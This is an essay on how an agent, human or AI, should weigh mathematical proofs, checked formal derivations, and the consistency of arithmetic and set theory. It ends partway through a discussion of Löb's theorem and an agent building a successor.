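Believing a computer's result about a proof seems similar to believing a clock. After a computer helped to prove in 1976 that four colors are enough for any map, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematical knowledge based on such proofs is empirical, because no person can survey the whole argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests distinguishing the computer's calculations, which may be entirely deductive, from our reason to believe the output, which is like our reason to believe an expert with a good record. That seems the better description, and it applies equally to an agent that reads a checker's report on the six-prime theorem.

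### An agent that learned arithmetic and an agent built with it

Suppose one agent learned arithmetic from many worked sums and textbooks, and another agent's designer wrote Peano's axioms into it. On Mill's view, the first agent has strong inductive evidence for the sums it has seen and weaker evidence for sums unlike them. The second relies on its designer's generalizations from experience, and it can add evidence of its own by counting things. On Quine's view, each agent has reason to believe arithmetic insofar as its beliefs as a whole predict what it observes, wherever the arithmetic came from. If the second agent cannot revise its axioms, it must blame every failed prediction on something else.

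On Burge's view, the learner's knowledge of arithmetic can be a priori if the data merely supplied the concepts it now uses to work out sums. But if it answers "4" only because that answer was common in the data, its belief rests on the data. The built agent may be entitled to rely on its axioms if it understands them, but it is not justified in believing them merely because someone installed them. Chisholm could allow either agent a priori knowledge of short proofs, but he would deny it for any proof so long that the agent has to rely on its records.

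Paseau's point about testimony applies most directly to the learner, which took much of its mathematics from textbooks. The built agent can prove its own theorems, but proof doesn't help it justify its axioms. Each axiom can be proved trivially by stating it, and Paseau notes that the same is true of a false axiom. By Yudkowsky's second premise, the installed axioms are right only by coincidence unless the designer chose them through a process connected with the facts.

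The designer might also make a typing error. In Peano's original version, the numbers began at 1, and the first axiom for addition was in effect x + 1 = Sx. Suppose the designer types x + 1 = x instead, but gets the other axiom, x + Sy = S(x + y), right. Since 2 = S1, the agent derives 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S2 = 3. It will not run into a contradiction, because both axioms are true of the number of posts when two fences are joined at a shared post. A defender of a priori knowledge can say that the agent has learned truths about an operation other than addition. But to discover that this operation does not describe earplugs on a table, the agent has to count some earplugs or rely on someone who has. If it is certain that its axioms describe them, it will put two earplugs next to two others, see four, and conclude that an extra one has appeared.

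## How much confidence a checked proof deserves

An agent with the right axioms can still make mistakes when it reasons from them. Suppose it gets each step of a proof wrong with probability 0.001, independently of the other steps. It then gets every step of a 1,000-step proof right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) trace this argument to Hume and point out that it would make mathematical knowledge less justified than ordinary beliefs.

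However, 0.37 is the probability that the proof contains no mistake, which is different from the probability that the theorem is true. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a bad proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relies on factoring p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. This factorization is wrong, because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative when x ≥ −1, so the theorem is still true.

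If the axioms are true and the proof has no mistake, the theorem is true. Suppose the agent takes the axioms as true and gives probability 0.37 to the proof having no mistake. Its credence in the theorem should then be 0.37 + 0.63c, where c is the probability that the theorem is true given that the proof has a mistake. If c is 0.5, the credence is 0.685. If c is 0.9, it is about 0.94.

### How often published proofs are wrong

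The essayist Gwern Branwen has collected estimates and stories about mistakes in published mathematics. He separates bad proofs of true theorems from proofs of false ones, and c depends on this distinction. Gian-Carlo Rota told a story about the editors of David Hilbert's collected papers, who found the papers full of errors and hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. After three years she had repaired everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that ZFC can neither prove nor refute. This suggests c was high for Hilbert, but he was an unusually good judge of which statements are true.

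Estimates of the overall error rate are much less reliable. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in *How to Write a Proof* that anecdotal evidence suggests as many as a third of published mathematics papers contain mistakes, including false theorems. Nobody got that figure by checking a random sample of papers line by line. People also look harder for mistakes in famous papers and remember embarrassing mistakes better. An agent can conclude from such evidence that mistakes are common and often repairable, but it can't get a reliable value for c, let alone for the error rate per step.

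### Proofs as networks

Mathematicians are usually much more than 94% sure of a well-established theorem. Viteri and DeDeo attribute this to proofs being networks of claims, in which a lemma may support several later claims and a claim may have several lines of support. Suppose either of two independent 500-step arguments would establish a conclusion. At an error rate of 0.001 per step, each argument has a 39% chance of containing a mistake, but the chance that both do is only 15%. A single chain of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of containing a mistake.

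A conclusion can also support its premises. As Russell thought, deriving 1 + 1 = 2 from some axioms supports the axioms more than it supports the sum. Viteri and DeDeo call this abduction, and their model includes support in both directions.

At any moment in the model, a simulated reasoner either believes or disbelieves each claim. Links join the claim to those it depends on and to those that depend on it. Each linked claim that the reasoner believes multiplies the odds of this one by e^(2β), where β is the strength of the link. The corresponding error rate per step is

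ε = 1/(1 + e^(2β))

so at an error rate of 1%, each believed neighbor multiplies the odds by 99. Physicists use the same mathematics, the Ising model, to describe how atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbors.

The simulation starts with a mild bias toward belief. In the main runs, the reasoner initially believes each claim with probability 0.75. The simulation then revisits the claims repeatedly, switching each between belief and disbelief with a probability that depends on its neighbors. The degree of belief in a claim is the fraction of time that the reasoner believes it.

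Viteri and DeDeo applied the model to 48 proofs, ranging from the Pythagorean theorem to the four-color theorem, written in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. Most of the resulting networks had more than 10,000 claims after repeated claims were merged. They also built four smaller networks by hand from Euclid's *Geometry*, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using only the dependencies mentioned in the texts.

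Belief jumps from uncertainty to near-certainty once the error rate per step falls below roughly 10%, which Viteri and DeDeo call an epistemic phase transition. At an error rate of 1%, average belief in the final theorem was above 0.99 for most of the Coq proofs, even though a single chain of 500 such steps would almost certainly contain a mistake. Support along any one path between two claims weakens exponentially as the path gets longer, but the number of paths can grow exponentially too, and the two effects balance at the transition.

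The jump cannot happen in a chain or a simple tree of claims, because these have only one path between any two claims. In other networks, if the starting probability is close to 0.5, part of the network may settle into disbelief, which spreads as easily as belief. A proof made of modules, groups of claims with many links to each other and few to the rest, limits that spread because the reasoner can come to believe one module without first settling the others.

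The two directions of support must also be balanced. If the reasoner relies too heavily on how plausible the conclusions seem, doubts about a conclusion spread to its premises, and even the best axioms cannot overcome those doubts. Viteri and DeDeo call this the abductive paradox, because greater confidence in one kind of reasoning can lower confidence in the theorem.

At the 1% error rate, belief in Fermat's Last Theorem reached only 0.94, compared with 0.91 for Spinoza's *Ethics*. Viteri and DeDeo say the result for Fermat is partly because Wiles wrote his proof for people, who don't need a reference to every common lemma. He could have raised the figure by adding cross-references, which is a reason not to take these numbers literally.

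A more serious limitation is that the model may explain why mathematicians are so confident, but it doesn't show that their confidence is justified, because nothing in the simulation depends on whether the steps are valid. About three-quarters of the claims start out believed, and past the transition this majority causes the rest to be believed too. A false theorem with a plausible, well-connected proof could presumably come to be believed in the same way. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that mathematicians might come to believe a flawed proof just as explosively, and that finding out whether flawed proofs have a different structure would require a collection of them.

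### Several proofs of the same theorem

Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, ask what a fallible reasoner should believe. They represent the whole community of mathematicians as a machine that makes random errors. It keeps lists of open questions and accepted claims. It runs forever, adding questions, trying to answer them, and moving any answered question to the list of claims. Occasionally it deletes an old claim. An answer classifies a formula as a theorem, the negation of a theorem, undecidable, or not a proper formula. Because the errors are random, a second run could give different answers. Wolpert and Kinney assume that the answers settle down in the long run, and they take the probability of an answer to be the probability that the machine ends up with it.

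Wolpert and Kinney also assume that the credences of today's mathematicians match these long-run probabilities. This is a strong assumption, because nobody knows what mathematicians will believe in the far future. Also, an error that mathematicians never corrected would count as true in the model. But the two arguments they draw from the model apply Bayes' rule, and they work equally well if the truth replaces the community's final verdict.

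Abduction is justified because, if learning claim A would make claim B more probable, then learning B makes A more probable. This is why the six-prime theorem is some evidence for Goldbach's conjecture.

The other argument concerns multiple proofs. When mathematicians who already accept some lines of reasoning for a claim accept another, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the claim by a ratio: the probability that they would accept the new line if the claim is a theorem, divided by the probability that they would accept it if the claim isn't. Every new line with a ratio above 1 therefore raises the credence. One equation in Wolpert and Kinney's derivation states that the ratio equals the odds that the claim was a theorem before the new line appeared. This is a mistake, because irrelevant information has a ratio of 1 whatever the odds were. Their conclusion is still true and doesn't need the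 equation.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has credence 0.5 in a claim, and that referees accept a proof for 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. An accepted proof multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, from 1:1 to 16:1, a credence of 0.94. If the claim then gets a second accepted proof, and the referees' errors on the two are independent, the odds rise to 256:1, a credence of 0.996.

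However, the two proofs may share a lemma, an author or a referee, so a mistake missed in one may also be missed in the other. Suppose a false claim that already has one accepted proof gets a second with probability 0.5 instead of 0.05, while the probability for a true claim stays at 0.8. The second proof then multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the credence is 0.96. If the probability for a false claim is also 0.8, the second proof adds no evidence and the credence stays at 0.94. A proof by a different method is therefore usually better evidence than a variation on the old one.

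The prior also matters. If the agent began with credence 0.01 because most experts expect the claim to be false, one accepted proof would raise its credence only to 0.14, and two independent proofs would raise it to 0.72.

### Derivations that nobody has seen

Another common reason for trusting an ordinary proof is that someone could in principle expand it into a formal derivation. Andrzej Pelc argues in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2009) that this cannot add to our confidence. The formal derivation of a difficult theorem might be too long for any person or machine to go through, and we don't know that a shorter one exists. We believe a derivation exists only because we already believe the ordinary proof.

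Pelc's argument seems right about any particular derivation that nobody has produced. An agent might still trust accepted proofs that no one has formalized because mathematicians who try to formalize accepted proofs usually succeed, but its evidence would then be the record of past attempts. The argument also does not apply when a program has checked every line of an actual derivation and reported the result.

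### Whether any proof justifies a credence of 1

Further checks can bring a credence closer to 1, but Yudkowsky argues in *Infinite Certainty* that it should never get there. On his account, someone who is 99.99% confident of a statement is claiming that they could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks people might manage this for statements like 2 + 2 = 4, but not for statements like "53 is a prime number". At 99.9999%, they would have to be wrong only about once in a million statements, which would take about a year to say. A credence of 1 would mean never being wrong, and nobody whose brain can malfunction can promise that. Later evidence also could never lower a credence of 1.

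A confidence of 99.99% that 53 is prime is probably too low. To show that it is prime, one only has to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7, because 11² is larger than 53. Someone who made 10,000 such statements would get tired, and mistakes due to tiredness tell us little about four divisions that a person has carefully done three times. But this is not a reason to raise the confidence all the way to 1.

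A better reply appears in the comments on the essay, where a reader asks about the law of non-contradiction (a statement and its negation are not both true). Probability theory depends on this law, so an agent that doubts the law has reason to doubt its own calculation of how much to doubt. Probabilism also requires a credence of 1 in the law, so an agent with a credence of 0.9999 has broken the rules that normally give credences their meaning.

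Rafal Smigrodski, whom Yudkowsky quotes, holds that we can use the mathematics behind Bayes' rule without being certain of it. In practice this seems right, just as someone can use a calculator they think might be faulty. But the agent then needs something other than standard probability theory to explain what its credence in the law means. One candidate is the weaker betting standard that a logical inductor meets. The reply is much weaker for a theorem with a 1,000-step proof, because nobody needs the theorem to calculate a probability.

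### What a proof assistant leaves to trust

A proof assistant, such as Coq or Lean, is a program that checks formal proofs and helps people write them. A relatively small part of the program, the kernel, checks every step, so a bug elsewhere should not cause the program to accept a bad proof. An agent that relies on the result still has to trust the axioms, the kernel, the compiler that translated the kernel into machine code, and the hardware. It also has to trust that the formal statement means what people think it means.

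Kernels, compilers and hardware have all had faults. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used Coq to verify a version of its own kernel, and wrote in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug in Coq per year. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by giving them randomly generated programs. In 1994, Thomas Nicely discovered while doing calculations about prime numbers that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong.

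Such faults rarely affect whether a particular theorem's proof is checked correctly. The fault has to affect the step where the proof goes wrong, and a different kernel on a different computer is unlikely to have the same fault. The risk is somewhat higher when an AI system tries thousands of variations until the kernel accepts one, since a long search may trigger a bug that no human author would have.

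The meaning of the formal statement is harder to check by machine. Lean, for example, defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formal theorem that involves subtraction may differ from what its author intended. Someone has to read the statement, but this is much less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) came with a Lean proof of every result. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, anyone checking the translation has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages.

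Reading the statement can justify trust in the theorem, but not in a paper accompanying the formal proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

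Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean code with the paper and found that the two do not match. A lemma in the paper bounds the size of one function using four more derivatives of a second function than of the first. The closest Lean theorem needs five more, so it is weaker. Another estimate differs in both content and argument. A mathematician who uses the paper's version of either result therefore gets no assurance from Lean.

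They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The bad proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 shows how such a mismatch can arise. Bastounis and colleagues gave it to ChatGPT and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof that used the right factorization, and Lean accepted it. Someone who took this as a check of the original argument would go on believing the wrong factorization. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no program can solve. But that result is about all possible texts, and the three mathematicians were still able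 to compare one lemma with its Lean counterpart.

Mathematicians told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have learned very little from its 166 pages. Their confidence must come mostly from the checker. Little of it can come from the backward support that Viteri and DeDeo describe, because a reader who can't follow the intermediate claims can't judge whether they are plausible.

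### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Unlike the August release, this one included many results without a formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors.

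OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problem, whereas Infobae, relying on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

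The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have checked all the others in a day. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, says that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the 722 to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. Seven weeks after the release, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report, still described the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture as unchecked and hard to understand.

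The withdrawals also show that papers can share an error, since three were withdrawn because of one wrong sign. Some families contain alternative proofs of the same result. The same model wrote all of these proofs, so an agent should give a second one less weight than it would if someone else had found it independently.

An agent would also need to know how OpenAI chose what to publish. Suppose the model produced a supposed proof for nearly all of the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI discarded those with visible mistakes. Many of the remaining proofs could then have mistakes that are hard to see. If the model instead produced no proof for most problems, the ones it did produce would deserve more trust. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help show which of these happened.

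An agent that has read the formal statement of a result with a Lean proof can be very confident in the result without knowing any of this. For results without one, it has to combine the model's record, expert opinion and any other relevant evidence. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that one manuscript claims the Riemann zeta function is never zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, because it puts every zero at real part 1/2 apart from the known ones at negative even numbers. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis obtained with the company's model Claude, and 72news.ru repeats a newspaper's report that researchers have verified it. If they are right, the claim about 7/8 is true even if OpenAI's proof of it contains a mistake.

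## What supports the belief that the axioms are consistent

When a checker accepts a formal proof, the agent learns at most that the theorem follows from the axioms. This is little evidence that the theorem is true if the axioms contradict each other, because everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a system proves both A and not-A. A implies "A or B" for any statement B, and "A or B" together with not-A implies B. An inconsistent system therefore proves both the six-prime theorem and its negation, and a flawless checker would accept both proofs.

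### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

The obvious way to rule out a contradiction is to prove that the axioms are consistent. Logicians can code derivations in Peano arithmetic (PA) as numbers, so "PA has no derivation of 0 = 1" becomes a statement about numbers, called Con(PA).

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that if PA is consistent, PA does not prove Con(PA). The same holds for any system, including ZFC, that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

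Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when PA does not prove G. If PA proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof in PA, since checking a derivation is a routine calculation. But "G has a proof in PA" is equivalent to not-G, so PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. This argument can be carried out inside PA, so PA proves that Con(PA) implies G. If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G and so be inconsistent.

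Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives no reason to think that PA is inconsistent. It also takes away less reassurance than it might seem to, because a proof of Con(PA) inside PA would not have shown whether PA is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, likewise argues that a system's proof of its own consistency should not reassure anyone who doubts the system.

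A system's proof that it is inconsistent can be equally misleading. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "PA is inconsistent", so adding that statement as an axiom gives a consistent system that falsely proves itself inconsistent.

### Proofs from other assumptions

ZFC proves that PA is consistent. In ZFC, one can construct the set of natural numbers and show that every axiom of PA is true of it. The rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, so every theorem of PA is true of the natural numbers. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA does not prove it. Chow points out that much weaker axioms than those of ZFC are enough for this proof, and that it settles the question by the usual standards of mathematics.

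But someone who seriously doubts PA is unlikely to trust a proof that assumes infinite sets. In a 2010 lecture, the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky asked mathematicians to take seriously the possibility that PA is inconsistent. He discussed two standard consistency proofs and found neither convincing. According to Chow, he noted that some properties PA can express are uncomputable, meaning that no program can decide which numbers have them. Someone might then wonder whether all such properties are meaningful, as the proof in ZFC assumes.

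Every consistency proof assumes something, and a doubter can always ask for a proof of that too. But a proof can still help if its assumptions are easier to believe than its conclusion. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of Con(PA) in any system whose theorems are all theorems of PA, but not in a system that is weaker than PA in some ways and stronger in others.

Gerhard Gentzen found such a proof in 1936. He started from primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weak system for reasoning about calculations, whose formulas do not contain "for all" or "there exists". He then added a principle about sequences that keep getting smaller.

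A simple version of the principle concerns pairs of whole numbers from 0 up, ordered by their first numbers, with the second numbers used only to break ties. If a sequence starts at (2, 5) and gets smaller at every step, the next pair could be (2, 4), but it could also be (1, 1,000,000), because a lower first number allows any second number. Nobody can say in advance how many steps the sequence will take, but it must end, because the first number can fall only twice, and while the first number stays the same, the second must fall at every step.

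Gentzen needed this principle for more complicated objects, the ordinals below ε₀ (epsilon-nought). Chow describes them as lists nested to any finite depth. Each list is either empty or a finite row of smaller lists, with no entry larger than the one before it. One compares two lists entry by entry from the left, as in a dictionary. Gentzen's principle is that a sequence of these lists cannot keep getting smaller forever. PA proves this for each fixed depth, but not for all depths at once.

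Gentzen assigned one of these ordinals to every derivation in PA. He then showed how to turn any derivation of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce a sequence of ordinals that got smaller forever. There is no such sequence, so PA has no derivation of a contradiction.

Gentzen's system proves Con(PA), which PA does not. But it does not prove everything that PA does, because it lacks PA's mathematical induction for statements containing "for all" or "there exists". So a person could accept his principle of transfinite induction without first accepting all of PA.

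*An Introduction to Categorical Proof Theory* (2024) mentions the objection that a theory which uses infinite ordinals cannot count as finitary, meaning free of assumptions about the infinite. *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) quotes the Bourbaki group of mathematicians, who thought that the certainty of Gentzen's reasoning was "essentially a matter of personal psychology for each mathematician". Chow's lists partly answer the first objection, since each list is finite. But he acknowledges that the general form of the principle is about arbitrary infinite sequences of lists.

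I think Gentzen's proof should make someone who accepts the argument about pairs more confident that PA is consistent, because it is hard to name a depth of nesting at which that kind of argument fails. It raises that confidence much less for someone who already finds PA's axioms obvious.

### The record of use

According to Chow, most mathematicians cannot state the axioms of ZFC precisely, so their confidence in it presumably doesn't come from studying a consistency proof. In *Mathematical instrumentalism, Gödel’s theorem, and inductive evidence*, Paseau gives other reasons for confidence. David Hilbert had hoped to prove, by elementary means, that the abstract parts of mathematics never lead to false elementary results. Gödel's theorem is generally thought to have ended that hope. Paseau replies that strong inductive evidence, meaning any evidence for a claim other than a proof of it,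 could take the place of such a proof.

His first reason is that mathematicians have looked for a contradiction in ZFC for about a century, working forward from the axioms and backward from falsehoods, and haven't found one. Ernst Zermelo wrote the original axioms in 1908 to block known paradoxes, such as Russell's. Russell had asked whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself, and either answer leads to a contradiction.

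Some of this work is stronger evidence than the rest. Franklin explains in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice* (2020) that, by Bayes' theorem, a successful prediction supports a hypothesis more when the prediction was surprising. So another routine calculation that ends without a contradiction is almost no evidence that ZFC is consistent, because everyone expected that result. A failed attempt to rebuild Russell's paradox within ZFC is better evidence, as is a capable skeptic's failure to prove an inconsistency. In 2011, for example, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that even a small part of PRA is inconsistent, but Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

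Paseau also cites partial results. ZFC without its axiom of infinity is consistent if PA is. If ZFC is inconsistent, it is still inconsistent without the axiom of choice, so someone who dislikes that axiom because it implies the Banach–Tarski theorem cannot blame it for a contradiction. Gödel and Gentzen each proved that PA is consistent if its intuitionist version is, even though intuitionists reject some of PA's logic. The two theories in each of these pairs are either both consistent or both inconsistent. An agent therefore should not count the failure to find a contradiction in PA and the failure to find one in its intuitionist version as two independent pieces of evidence.

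Set theorists have proposed many axioms to extend ZFC, some of which are incompatible. Several plausible candidates seem to imply the same further axiom, about infinite games. Paseau reports that set theorists take this agreement as strong evidence for that axiom and for ZFC. The agreement seems to be weaker evidence that ZFC is consistent, because any contradiction in ZFC would also be in every extension of it.

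Paseau thinks perhaps the strongest evidence is that people have a clear picture of what the axioms describe. In the picture for ZFC, one starts with the empty set and repeatedly forms all sets of things already formed. In the picture for PA, one starts with 0 and keeps taking the next number. He thinks this picture of the numbers explains PA's consistency better than Gentzen's proof does. Theories with widely shared pictures of this kind have usually been consistent, and Paseau says we know this only from past cases. Frege's theory of sets is a counterexample, but Russell found the contradiction when only a few logicians had read it.

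Set theorists are extremely confident that the axioms are consistent. At a conference in 2006, Hugh Woodin promised to resign his professorship if anyone found a contradiction in a certain theory much stronger than ZFC, and to demand that the position go to the first person who did.

### How long a contradiction might be

The value of this record depends on whether people would have found a contradiction by now if there was one. Suppose an agent starts with credence 0.9 that ZFC is consistent, and thinks that a century of work would have uncovered any contradiction with probability 0.9. Since nobody has found one, Bayes' rule gives

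Cr(consistent | none found) = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.989

If the chance of uncovering a contradiction was only 0.2, the credence rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.918.

Nobody can try every derivation, or even every fairly short one. A language with 20 symbols has about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols. Paseau mentions large searches by automated systems, without giving a count, and concedes that fewer cases may have been checked than for Goldbach's conjecture. Levy (2022), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, reports that computers have verified Goldbach's conjecture up to about 4 × 10¹⁸.

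The searches would still be informative if contradictions tend to be short. The classic paradoxes of set theory take only a line or two, which suggests to Paseau that a contradiction in ZFC might be short too. But he also cites Kenneth Kunen's proof that a plausible-looking extension of ZFC is inconsistent, where the contradiction is not obvious. Paseau concludes that it is hard to say which case ZFC resembles. There is also a selection effect, because people are more likely to find short contradictions.

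If PA is consistent, no program can calculate, for every theory formed by adding one axiom to PA, a proof length within which a contradiction must appear if there is one. With such a program, we could find out whether PA proves any given sentence s by adding not-s to PA and looking for a contradiction up to that length. But no program can decide for every s whether a consistent PA proves it.

The distant digit of pi gives a more concrete example. Adding to PA an axiom that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is 0, or 1, and so on up to 9, produces ten systems. PA proves which digit is right, so at least nine of the ten are inconsistent. Yet a century of searching would probably not find a contradiction in any of them. An inconsistent system can mislead an agent even when the proof of a contradiction is too long to find, because in nine of these systems the added axiom is a false theorem with a one-line proof.

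Nobody chose the axioms of ZFC by guessing, however. A picture of sets supports them, whereas no picture favors one digit over another in the ten systems. The lack of a known contradiction in ZFC is therefore much better evidence when combined with the picture of sets than it would be alone.

The cases people can check may also be unrepresentative. For example, a standard formula overestimates the number of primes up to x for every x that anyone has checked. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it underestimates the number for some larger x, and Paseau puts the first such x at about 10³¹⁶.

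He has two replies to this worry. The first is that derivations have no single natural order, so the ones people have examined are not like the first few numbers in a series. The second is that if the derivations within human reach can be called unrepresentative, so can all scientific evidence, because it too comes from what people can reach. The first reply seems right. The second is weaker, because the argument about search lengths is a specific reason to expect that some inconsistent systems have only very long contradictions, and physicists don't usually have such a reason to distrust their samples.

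### Whether induction is enough for belief

Levy rejects the inductive case altogether. He thinks we should doubt any mathematical statement until a proof or a reliable intuition supports it. By "doubt" he means a lack of belief, not a belief that the statement is false. He applies this even to the smallest even number that nobody has yet checked against Goldbach's conjecture. He thinks we should resist the temptation to believe that this number is the sum of two primes, despite the strong inductive evidence.

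A theory can be inconsistent even if many clever people have studied it and found no contradiction. The logician Joel David Hamkins gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Before Andrew Wiles proved it, many clever people had tried and failed to refute its negation, even though the negation was inconsistent with the axioms.

This example shows that failed refutations alone are not sufficient evidence of consistency. But an inductive agent living before Wiles would also have known that mathematicians had proved the theorem for many individual exponents, which was evidence that its negation was inconsistent. The agent's total evidence was therefore much less misleading than the example suggests.

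Paseau's best argument is that mathematicians already rely on induction for most of what they know. They use it when they trust a textbook and also when they read a proof. Published proofs leave gaps, and mathematicians believe these gaps can be filled because people have filled similar ones before. If induction cannot justify belief, very few people are justified in believing Fermat's Last Theorem.

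Levy mentions the objection that trusting a proof checked by another person or a computer requires induction, and he sets it aside. An inductive agent cannot do that, because it learns the result of every long proof from some checker. Levy could reply that induction is legitimate about physical objects, including checkers, but not about numbers. Michael Rabin's primality test makes this distinction hard to maintain. Each round of the test uses a random number to check whether a given number is prime. A composite number passes one round with probability less than 1/4, so it passes 1,000 independent rounds with probability less than 4⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. According to Paseau, mathematicians adopt these probabilities as credences. An agent that accepted a 1,000-step proof but refused to believe the result of this test would be ignoring the better evidence.

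Levy's belief that PA is consistent rests on intuition. He finds the notion of a natural number, given by zero and successor "and nothing more", clear enough that every statement of arithmetic is objectively true or false. On this view, PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so it has no contradiction. Someone who doubts the intuition needs Gentzen's proof or something like it. Otherwise, Levy says, they must doubt even that PA has no contradiction shorter than a googolplex (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰).

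He also thinks that one must accept an intuition entirely or not at all. The intuition of an arbitrary function, which makes a separate choice for every input, supports the axiom of choice. It is also the main reason to believe in the consistency of third-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers, sets of numbers, and sets of those sets. So someone who rejects the axiom of choice because of the Banach–Tarski theorem should also stop believing that third-order arithmetic is consistent. This is a good objection to people who reject an intuition when they dislike its consequences but rely on it elsewhere.

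An inductive agent can instead give an intuition a credence of, say, 0.8. Levy rules this out because he thinks statistical reasoning is appropriate only where induction is allowed, so the all-or-nothing rule depends on his rejection of induction. He also notes that mathematicians stopped accepting geometrical intuition in proofs once they came to view it as unreliable. An agent needs some way to find out which of its intuitions are reliable, and the natural way is to check how often they have been right in the past. I therefore think Paseau is right that induction can support a high credence in consistency, although much of that support depends on the picture of numbers or sets that Levy calls intuition.

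### Löb's theorem

An agent can be confident that PA is sound and still be unable to use that confidence in its proofs. Löb's theorem states that for any sentence s:

If PA proves "if PA proves s, then s", then PA proves s.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which s is 0 = 1. Because PA refutes 0 = 1, the sentence "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent in PA to Con(PA). If PA proves Con(PA), then by Löb's theorem PA also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

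Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves s, then s", and we add not-s to PA as a new axiom. The new system proves that PA does not prove s, because if PA did, s would be true. If PA does not prove s, adding not-s cannot create a contradiction, so the new system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the new system is therefore inconsistent. So not-s contradicts PA, and PA proves s.

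PA therefore proves "if PA proves s, then s" only when it also proves s, which makes the conditional useless. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, wrote *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* under the pen name Squark (2014). In it, she considers adding a rule that allows the step from "PA proves s" to s. The rule creates a new system, and the same question arises about its proofs. Adding another rule for those proofs creates a third system, and so on without end.

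### An agent that builds a successor

Squark's example is a machine called Lucy that takes an action only if she can prove that it is good, meaning that it increases expected utility. Lucy is considering whether to turn herself into an improved machine, Lucy2, which will use the same axioms. She cannot predict Lucy2's decisions one by one, because Lucy2 will be better than she is at finding proofs. So she tries a general argument. Suppose the axioms are those of PA, with whatever Lucy needs in order to describe the world:

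1. Lucy2 will take an action only after proving from these axioms that the action is good.
2. So if Lucy2 takes an action, there is a proof from these axioms that the action is good.
3. If there is a proof from these axioms that an action is good, then it is good.
4. So every action that Lucy2 takes will be good.

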